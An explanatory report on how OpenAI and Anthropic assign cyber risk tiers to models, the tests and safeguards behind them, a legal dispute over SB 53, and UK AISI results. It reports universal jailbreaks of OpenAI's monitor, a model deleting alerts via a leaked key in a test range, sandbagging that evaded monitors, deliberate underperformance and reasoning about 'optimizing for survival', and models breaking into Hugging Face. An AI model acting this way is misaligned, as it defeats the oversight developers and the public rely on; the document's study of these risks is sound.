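# Cyber risk tiers for AI models: developers' classifications and outside assessments

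## How a cyber risk tier is assigned and what it triggers

Several companies that build large AI models test how much each new model could help someone break into computer systems, then assign the model a risk tier. For a model in a higher tier, the company must have stronger safeguards in place (trained refusals, automated filters, monitoring, account bans, limits on who may use the model) before it releases the model or, at the top, before it continues developing it. The company defines the tiers, runs most of the tests and decides which tier applies.

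OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two risk tiers for cyber capability, High and Critical, and describes the procedure for assigning a model to one. Anthropic and Google use their own schemes.

### The chain of an attack

A cyberattack usually takes several steps, and an AI model can be strong at one and weak at the next. The attacker first finds a flaw in a piece of software, then needs an exploit, which is a working method of using the flaw to make the system do something its owner did not permit. An exploit typically gives access to one machine, often with few privileges, so the attacker must then gain more privileges, collect passwords and move through the network to the target machine. There the attacker might copy customer records or stop a production line.

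OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, divides the danger into similar steps: "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use, and attack scaling". Scaling multiplies the harm from the other steps, because a model that can carry out the whole attack unattended can attack a thousand targets at once, while a criminal group would run out of skilled people.

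Defenders need the same skills as attackers. The maintainer of a web browser wants to find its flaws before attackers do, and may have to build an exploit to show that a flaw is serious. A security firm hired to test a client's network carries out the entire attack chain with permission. OpenAI makes this point in its October 2026 policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Training these skills out of a model would take them from defenders as well as attackers, so the tiers mostly trigger controls on use. One of these is trusted access, which gives vetted users cyber capabilities that the developer blocks for everyone else.

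### The wording of High and Critical

OpenAI's framework covers only "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An ordinary ransomware attack falls far below that. A capability is High if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to such harm, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route without ready precedent. For cyber, OpenAI turns these general definitions into capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do to reach each level.

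A model reaches OpenAI's High tier if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". OpenAI introduces these two ways with the word "including", so a model might also reach High in another way.

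A model also reaches Critical by meeting either of two criteria. Under the first, a model equipped with tools must be able to find zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) and build working exploits for them, "of all severity levels". It must do so "without human intervention" and in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Under the second, the model must "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when the user gives it only a goal.

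OpenAI defines none of the words that matter most here:

- **"Hardened"** suggests strong, up-to-date defences. But High has "reasonably hardened" and Critical has plain "hardened", and nothing fixes the distance between them. Is a fully patched office network hardened if nobody watches the alarms?
- **"Many"** has no number. One browser and one operating system are both critical systems in the everyday sense, and a reader could fairly deny that two is many.
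- **"All severity levels"** most naturally means that the model's exploits must extend to the gravest flaws. A stricter reader could demand a demonstrated spread from minor to grave.
- **"Without human intervention"** leaves open whether a person may choose the target, set up the tools or restart a stalled run.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published soon after the 2025 text, called the High threshold "pretty vague" and the Critical one "extremely high". It objected more sharply to the word "automating" in the High threshold, which could miss AI that enormously strengthens human attackers well before it automates their work.

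OpenAI's later paraphrase partly met the objection. In December 2025, OpenAI explained High as the ability either to write working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems or to "meaningfully assist" with complicated, stealthy intrusions, which is a lower bar than automating them. But if such exploits already count as High, the exploit criteria for the two tiers are separated almost entirely by the phrases "many", "all severity levels" and "without human intervention".

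OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats both thresholds nearly word for word as its Tiers 2 and 3. But it sets a far lower bar for catastrophic harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

This wording still appears to be in force, as OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement for the 2025 text by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company would revise the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company had concluded that a text dating mostly from December 2023 no longer fitted the systems it was building. In the 2025 text, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. However, two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's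 *Path to Astra* (2026) placed a model in Critical for the first time and left both conditions unchanged. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework" for its newer training practices.

### Tests, and why they give a lower bound

Developers can't test a model directly against a tier's written definition, so they measure proxies. The easiest to run is the capture-the-flag task, a contained hacking exercise that the model solves by retrieving a hidden string. Testers can run hundreds of these tasks and grade them automatically, but most cover only one or two steps of an attack. Exploit benchmarks test whether the model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. In a cyber range, which is a simulated network, testers record how far the model gets through an attack that requires many steps in sequence.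 However, a range without active defenders is weak evidence of how the model would perform against hardened targets.

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. These are scores at which a model may have reached a tier. OpenAI acknowledges in the later framework that some tests can help rule out a tier but cannot show that a model belongs in it. A model that fails easy exercises will probably fail hard ones, but it may solve the easy ones and still be unable to carry out a real attack, such as breaking into a bank's systems.

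A test can rule out a tier only if the tester tried hard to bring out the model's abilities, a process called elicitation. A model that has an ability can still fail a test because of a poor prompt, the wrong tools, too little computing time or a trained habit of refusing. OpenAI therefore commits to testing at the highest settings, with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and a variant that almost never refuses. If it plans to release a model's parameters, it would also consider training the model further, since an attacker could do the same. Even then, it treats a one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Although a success proves that the ability exists, a failure shows only that this tester did not bring it out at the time, and attackers have months after release to find better methods.

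A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors.

The lower bound applies to ability in the test setting and is little evidence of real-world damage. A score can also overstate a model's ability, for instance if its training data includes the published flaws used in the test. OpenAI built a second exploit benchmark from more recent flaws for that reason.

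### From results to a decision

Before release, OpenAI runs the automated tests on every model that the framework covers. The framework also covers large updates, significant new features and agents that only OpenAI's own staff use, if they push the frontier of capability far enough. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve human experts who attack systems with the model's help, or outside testers. The group considers the scores, but its finding is a "holistic judgment", so two careful people could reach different findings from the same report.

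That latitude allows precautionary classification, in which a developer places a model in a tier because it cannot rule out that the model belongs there. OpenAI has done so "out of an abundance of caution", without direct evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. Readers therefore cannot tell from a tier label alone whether the developer demonstrated the capability or was unable to rule it out.

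Staff then write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could come about, matches each with safeguards, gives evidence that those safeguards work and estimates the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group may then recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which under the framework cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

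### What each tier triggers

The duties in the 2025 framework differ by stage:

| | During development | Large-scale internal use | Release to outside users |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | Security controls of a High standard, such as strict access limits and constant monitoring | Safeguards against a model that acts harmfully on its own | Safeguards against misuse that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
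| **Critical** | A halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard; then safeguards throughout development | The same, whether or not OpenAI plans a release | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, as for High |

To justify releasing a model rated High, OpenAI can argue that malicious users cannot get the help they want, because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks (inputs that make a model give help its safeguards should block). It can argue that monitoring will catch such users in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The evidence might come from attempts to break the safeguards or from bounties for jailbreaks. The word "sufficiently" in OpenAI's standard has no numerical threshold, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the required level of assurance as "very unclear".

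The framework's appendix illustrated safeguards only for High, which left a larger gap at Critical that OpenAI had to fill under pressure. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that the company could not rule out Critical for Astra and listed new controls: isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger encryption of the model's parameters, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. The "halt" was partial in practice, since OpenAI stopped only the work that did not yet meet these controls.

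OpenAI said the monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. By September, OpenAI had said that safeguards for such a model must protect against malicious users and against the model taking unauthorised actions by itself, both in development and at release.

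OpenAI also allows itself to lower the safeguards a tier requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change adds no meaningful risk overall. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

### Who checks from outside

Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), use public money to test models before release, by arrangement with developers. In response to a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, OpenAI said it had worked with both countries' institutes and with three private testers: METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now called Irregular). It said testers received early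 versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch.

Private testers, some commercial and some non-profit, often have access that no customer has. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), cyber testers tried models with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI offers all testers payment, which some decline, and the payment does not depend on the results. But testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, citing confidentiality and accuracy. Its sample contract treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

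METR (2026) evaluated a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards, and disclosed at the start of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave the testers access to their most capable internal models, and each then approved which of its non-public information could appear. A published finding that contradicts the developer deserves some extra weight because it appeared despite this review, while published agreement deserves a little less because a reader cannot know what the developer held back.

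In November 2026, OpenAI began hosting assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists their remit as alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but does not list cyber tiers.

Watchdog groups usually have no special access. They compare a developer's written commitments with the law and with the system cards it publishes, which report on a model's tests and safeguards. They can catch a duty that the company skipped, but not measure the model's abilities. Independent researchers can run their own tests, but they usually use the product that any customer can buy, with the safeguards switched on, so a refusal may hide an ability. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, remove that limit because researchers can strip out the refusals and train the model further for attack. Few can take this as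 far as the developer can, however. OpenAI observes that such worst-case experiments require infrastructure and expertise that are uncommon outside the major laboratories.

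## GPT-5.3-Codex: a High rating given as a precaution, and a complaint about safeguards

OpenAI first applied its High cyber tier on 5 February 2026, to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that works through long tasks on its own. In the previous three months, the company had rated two earlier models in the same line below High.

### Two models below the line

To turn the High threshold into something testable, OpenAI looked at past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm. It found that every one had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or stay hidden. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) pairs these skills with three tests:

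- **Capture-the-flag tasks** at professional level. One success in twelve tries counts as solving the task, so the score reflects the model's best work.
- **CVE-Bench**, a public collection of real flaws in web applications. The model must find and exploit a flaw in a running application without seeing the source code. OpenAI scores single attempts here, because it wants to know how reliably the model succeeds.
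- **A cyber range** that OpenAI built itself, with a separate network scenario for each kind of attack. One success in sixteen tries is a pass.

OpenAI treated strong results on all three evaluations as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the cyber range had no active defenders.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, missed the thresholds on the capture-the-flag tasks and on CVE-Bench. In the cyber range, it passed six of eight scenarios and got partway through a seventh using a misconfiguration the designers had not intended. The Safety Advisory Group recommended against a High rating but asked for harder tests, faster work on safeguards and better elicitation when outsiders test the models.

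There was a good reason for that last request. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that capture-the-flag scores had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI credited much of the improvement to compaction, which lets a model continue a task after it has filled its context window (the amount of text it can process at once). Irregular, an outside company, tested the same model and saw no improvement. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 9 of its 17 medium challenges and none of its 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 and 1. Irregular concluded that the model would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help. But it had not had time to use compaction fully, so its agreement with OpenAI's verdict is weak evidence. A month later, Irregular tested the next model with compaction switched on. The success rate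 on simulated network attacks rose from 37% to 79%, even though Irregular had left out the easy challenges. The newer model was probably better, but some of the increase must come from the way Irregular ran it.

On 10 December OpenAI warned that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios (*New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*) that the "forcing function" was the models' ability to work for extended periods. He added that defenders could catch the brute-force attacks this ability makes possible "pretty easily", which is relevant to whether such a model could beat even a "reasonably hardened" target.

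Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex and again did not rate it High. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the model had the company's best capture-the-flag results but made too many mistakes on CVE-Bench. OpenAI wrote that a pattern of even occasional mistakes is incompatible with attacks at scale. GPT-5.2-Codex did slightly worse than its predecessor in the range, and it solved nothing in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

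### What changed in February

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High but could not rule it out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" without that qualification (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*).

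| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's decision** | Below High | Below High | Treated as High |
| **Capture-the-flag** | 76% | Higher than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex |
| **CVE-Bench** | Below threshold | 87% | 90% |
| **Cyber range, December's 11 scenarios** | 9 passed | 8 passed | 10 passed |
| **Cyber range, February's 15 scenarios** | 9 passed (60%) | 8 passed (53%) | 12 passed (80%) |
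| **CyScenarioBench (Irregular)** | No result given | None solved | None solved |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench, the test that had kept GPT-5.2-Codex, which scored 87%, out of the High tier. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three of 102 attempts, which chance alone could easily produce. If the threshold was the same for both models, it lay between their scores, and a slightly unlucky run would have left GPT-5.3-Codex below High as well.

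The range results are better evidence of a real advance, though weaker than the rise from 53% to 80% suggests. On the eleven scenarios from December, GPT-5.3-Codex passed only one more than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had. It failed one that GPT-5.2-Codex had solved by an unintended route, which OpenAI had since closed. The difference is clearer in the four scenarios OpenAI added in February. GPT-5.3-Codex passed two of them, and neither earlier Codex model passed any. In one, the model had to realise that a server was running altered software, find a copy of the program, figure out how it worked and then break in. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed.

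GPT-5.3-Codex still failed the scenario in which it had to evade a detection system. On its first attempts, it set off too many alarms. It then found a key in a log that the testers had left exposed by mistake, used the key to enter the alarm system, deleted the alerts and took the flag. After OpenAI fixed this flaw, the model kept trying similar tricks without success. OpenAI therefore did not show that the model could evade a properly secured detection system.

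Outside testing gave mixed results. Irregular measured GPT-5.3-Codex's success rates at 86% on network attacks, 72% on finding and exploiting flaws and 53% on evasion. GPT-5.2-Thinking, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had not rated High, scored 100%, 80% and 53%. The scores aren't directly comparable, because Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's own coding tool, where it often gave up or asked for hints, and ran the older models in different software. Still, these figures give no reason to put GPT-5.3-Codex in a higher tier than its predecessors.

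CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had more worrying results. Its experts used the model to find previously unknown bugs in open and closed software, and the model was still producing new findings after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). This is direct evidence of automated discovery of flaws, which is half of one route into High. In its summary of CAISI's work, OpenAI does not say whether the model also turned the bugs into working exploits.

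On this evidence, "cannot rule out" is a fair description, because OpenAI had built its tests to show that a model was not High, and they no longer showed that. Altman claimed more than the company had demonstrated when he used the word "hits".

### The safeguards that came with the rating

OpenAI put several layers of protection between the model and a would-be attacker:

- **Training.** The model helps with ordinary security work and refuses clearly harmful actions, such as stealing credentials from someone else's system. When a request is risky but possibly legitimate, it gives the most useful answer it can without the dangerous details.
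- **Monitoring.** A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model judges how dangerous each one is. OpenAI can then block the answer or route the user to a weaker model.
- **Account enforcement.** OpenAI tracks risky use by each account over time and can warn, restrict or ban the user.
- **Delayed API access.** Paying ChatGPT users got the model at once. Goldman reported that OpenAI held back full access through its API, the interface through which customers' own software could run the model automatically and at scale.
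- **Trusted access.** OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) launched a pilot programme, based on identity checks, for people who defend systems.

Under Trusted Access for Cyber, any logged-in user had the advanced capabilities by default, and only those who often used them for high-risk work had to verify their identity. Approved uses included penetration testing (attacking a client's system with permission), analysing malware, and finding and exploiting flaws. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could apply to a separate, invite-only part of the programme. Members still could not build malware, steal data or test systems without authorisation. OpenAI also offered $10 million in API credits for defensive work.

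OpenAI's testing of these layers focused mostly on the second monitoring model, on which testers spent 3,526 hours. They found six universal jailbreaks that worked on all six sample requests and 14 more that worked on at least four. They also confirmed 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. The UK's AISI built a single-message universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests when allowed up to 200 tries for each.

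The monitor also raised many false alarms. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were actually high-risk or harmful, so human reviewers could overlook real attackers.

OpenAI still judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. It argued that new jailbreaks would be hard to find, that successful jailbreakers would still face detection and bans, and that it could quickly fix any jailbreak that became public. AISI's result is strong evidence against the first argument, at least for skilled attackers. The tests did not cover account bans or the bug bounty and rapid-repair programmes that OpenAI relied on to fix public jailbreaks.

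### The Midas Project's complaint

All of these measures guard against malicious users. The dispute that followed concerned the other danger for which OpenAI's framework provides, a model that misbehaves by itself. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported on 10 February that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, was accusing OpenAI of breaking the law. The argument has three premises:

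1. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) once a model has High cyber capability.
2. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High and deployed it without showing that it had those safeguards.
3. California's SB 53 obliges a large AI developer to follow the safety framework it has published.

If all three are true, OpenAI violated SB 53.

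OpenAI's system card strongly supports the second premise. The company was already using GPT-5.3-Codex internally and had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months. But the monitoring was asynchronous, meaning that it reviewed activity without stopping it. OpenAI conceded that the monitoring did not prevent harm in a way "that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks", though the company thought the results suggested that the model had little tendency to misbehave.

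OpenAI contested the first premise. In a note in the card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53. OpenAI did not argue in the card or in this statement that a precautionary High rating carries lighter duties.

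Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected the claim of ambiguity, saying "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". He was not neutral, because Encode was among the legislation's sponsors, according to a 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

### What the framework's text supports

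The 2025 framework has a table that lists the risk and the required safeguards for each tier. For High cyber capability, it requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. A reader checking what OpenAI had promised would look at this table first, and would side with the Midas Project.

OpenAI's phrase "in conjunction with" does appear in the same table, but in the risk column, where OpenAI explains that a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy might escape its sandbox or evade monitoring, and so undermine the company's control over every other risk. The heading of the safeguards column includes the term "risk-specific", so one can argue that the misalignment safeguards are meant only for this risk and have no purpose where it is absent. That is a reasonable explanation of why OpenAI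 wrote the rule, although the rule's wording doesn't include this limit.

Another passage can support either side. In a separate table of capabilities that OpenAI was still researching, the entry for long-range autonomy calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model has High capability in any tracked category. Taken literally, this covers every High model, but because the entry is about long-range autonomy, it could also be read as covering only High models that have long-range autonomy too.

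The appendix is harder for OpenAI to explain. It lists several claims the company may use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient, one of which is that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. Under the appendix, then, a lack of autonomy is something OpenAI must demonstrate to meet the requirement, but OpenAI treated it as a reason the requirement did not apply. The difference matters because the appendix suggests evaluations showing that the model "cannot act autonomously", and OpenAI admitted in February that it had no robust evaluations of long-range autonomy. It relied instead on proxies, such as the command-line test TerminalBench, and on the judgment of its own experts.

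*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis from April 2025, interpreted the rule as the Midas Project does, long before anyone had a stake in it. It listed misalignment safeguards among the requirements that High cyber capability triggers for large internal deployments, though it qualified this with "probably". Overall, the framework's text favours the Midas Project's reading, and OpenAI's reading is possible but strained.

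Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, it is unclear whether GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out a long series of actions "without being directed by a human", sufficient to realise a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. That is very close to automating an attack from start to finish, which is one of the routes into the High tier. OpenAI gave the model the higher rating because it could not rule out that the model could automate such an attack, but left out a safeguard because it was confident that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The two abilities are not identical, since the definition of autonomy includes deceiving people when an attack requires it, but OpenAI did not explain why it could be so much surer about autonomy than about automated attacks.

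The model failed every CyScenarioBench challenge, which supports OpenAI's position. But the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and OpenAI itself described models that work autonomously "for hours or even days" when it announced Trusted Access on the day of the release.

Apollo Research also found reason for caution when it tested the model for deception and sabotage. When told to sabotage another AI system, the model's best score in ten tries averaged 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It rarely deceived anyone unprompted, but it sometimes underperformed on purpose and reasoned about "optimizing for survival". Apollo noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on a model's inability to do harm, as OpenAI's argument about autonomy did. However, Apollo's tasks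 were short and did not test whether the model could hide its sabotage from realistic monitoring. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and the Midas Project later argued that this had refuted the autonomy argument.

### SB 53 and the authorities

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, five weeks before the release. It requires major AI developers to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, which it defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance. Penalties can reach millions of dollars, depending on how serious the violation is and how long it lasts.

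The law largely lets companies decide what goes in their frameworks. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described the standard as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", along with being honest about the plan and changing it when necessary. By that description, OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by amending its framework before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Instead, it used the card to explain what the framework meant and promised clearer wording in future versions.

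SB 53 also requires developers to report incidents, but this would not have exposed the missing safeguards. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, developers must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. A developer that skips a promised precaution without causing such harm doesn't have to report it, so outsiders have to find the omission in the company's documents, as the Midas Project did.

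No authority appears to have acted publicly on the February complaint. The attorney general's office told Fortune at the time that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In August, the office did open a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and at the end of September it announced that it had subpoenaed OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*).

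California Attorney General Rob Bonta then sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, as Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, and the complaint opens with the July attack. But its central allegation, that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, is close to the one the Midas Project made nine months earlier.

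## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5: similar test scores, different releases

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that could carry out a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. On 7 April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a few dozen organisations, for defensive work. On 23 April, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and announced its release to the general public. Anthropic was more cautious, although its main safety policy had no cyber tier that could have required it to restrict the release.

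### A policy without a cyber threshold

Anthropic's voluntary rules for catastrophic risk are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and a rewritten version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table of four capability thresholds, which a model crosses if it can:

- significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons
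- significantly help expert teams to make new weapons of this kind, with effects far worse than COVID-19
- commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, using extensive access to sensitive assets
- automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself

Cyberattacks are not on the list. A gang's use of a model to break into hospitals would not fall under the sabotage threshold, which concerns systems that people already rely on and trust with access. It would not fall under research either, because Anthropic's research tests cover only AI research for now.

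Crossing a threshold also triggers fewer requirements at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy tied the thresholds to AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required safeguards. Version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't, because a developer that pauses while others continue could leave the least careful companies in the lead. It promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and a discussion whenever it releases a significantly more capable model between reports. Risk Reports must cover at least the four threats, so Anthropic may add cyber risk but doesn't have to.

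In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53. The framework used tiers to judge several dangerous capabilities, including cyber offence. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had no cyber tiers, as a statement of best practice that might go beyond the law.

### Why Anthropic held Mythos Preview back

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on the day the new policy took effect. In testing, the model found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers with little human steering. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that attackers could use the same abilities if everyone had access, so it had chosen to release the model to a small number of partners for defensive use. It added in a footnote that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

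By then Anthropic had moved to version 3.1 of the policy, which it described as a much smaller update, and it assessed Mythos Preview against the same four threats. It concluded that catastrophic risks "remain low", but it withheld the model because of a danger not counted in its formal risk assessment.

*Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, an online commentary, took the footnote to mean that the policy had failed to control the release. A commenter found this too pessimistic, since Anthropic might have meant only that the model posed a specific threat of a kind the policy does not cover. That reading is probably right, but it implies that Anthropic could have changed its mind and released the model to everyone without breaking the policy. It is unclear from the footnote whether the compliance framework would have prevented such a release.

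*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* makes the narrower complaint that Anthropic missed the policy's deadline for publishing the discussion. Whether it did depends on when a release to partners counts as public deployment, and Anthropic mentions outside pilot users of earlier versions. Meeting the deadline would not have changed who got the model.

Anthropic ran the restricted release through Project Glasswing, a partnership to secure important software. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that about 40 organisations had access, including the project's 12 members. Anthropic monitored how they used the model but blocked nothing. Its classifiers looked for three kinds of work: work that is almost never innocent, such as writing computer worms; work that is sometimes legitimate but could do great harm, such as building exploits;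 and everyday security work, such as looking for flaws. Blocking any of these would have hindered the defenders Anthropic wanted to help. For general releases of strong cyber models, such as its later release of a Mythos-class model, Anthropic planned to block work such as writing worms, and to block exploit-building in many or most cases.

### Why OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 below Critical

By April, GPT-5.5 was nearing the maximum score on the tests that had put GPT-5.3-Codex in the High tier in February. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the new model passed 14 of the 15 cyber range scenarios, including the one in which GPT-5.3-Codex had failed to evade a detection system. It also solved 7 of the 11 challenges in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, where GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none. These results left little doubt that GPT-5.5 was at least High, and OpenAI had to show that it was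 not Critical.

OpenAI used a harder test, VulnLMP, for this. GPT-5.5 received the source code of widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, and pursued many lines of attack in parallel over several days. A crash counted only as a lead, and to get more credit the model had to prove to a separate checker that it had gained something an attacker could use. It found credible memory flaws and in some cases could read or alter memory in a controlled way, but it never produced a complete working exploit without help. OpenAI attributed this to poor judgment about which leads deserved more work.

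That is reasonable evidence against a Critical rating, though another tester might get more out of the model. Outside testers did not contradict it. Irregular judged that GPT-5.5 might remove some bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, which is close to the wording of the High threshold, but found it weak at staying hidden. CAISI's experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found zero-days in major operating systems and browsers and turned many of them into working exploits. That is closer to OpenAI's Critical threshold than anything OpenAI reported about GPT-5.5. A strict reader could still decline to call the model Critical, because the threshold's wording, such as "many" systems and "all severity levels", is so vague. Some evidence also supports withholding the label, since Anthropic reported that in one outside test the model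 found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with the same layers of protection as GPT-5.3-Codex, but made them stricter. Users outside Trusted Access were not supposed to get help searching for flaws at scale or chaining them into an exploit.

### AISI's tests of both models

AISI tested both models on the same tasks. Its suite includes 95 capture-the-flag tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover reverse engineering, web attacks, cryptography, and finding and exploiting flaws. On the harder tiers, AISI gave each model five tries at every task and up to 50 million tokens per try. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at these tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our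 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

AISI also has a 32-step cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a corporate network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a network of four subnets with around 20 machines. The model starts inside the network without any credentials. It must find flaws, steal passwords and move from machine to machine until it controls the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best at the time, averaged 16.

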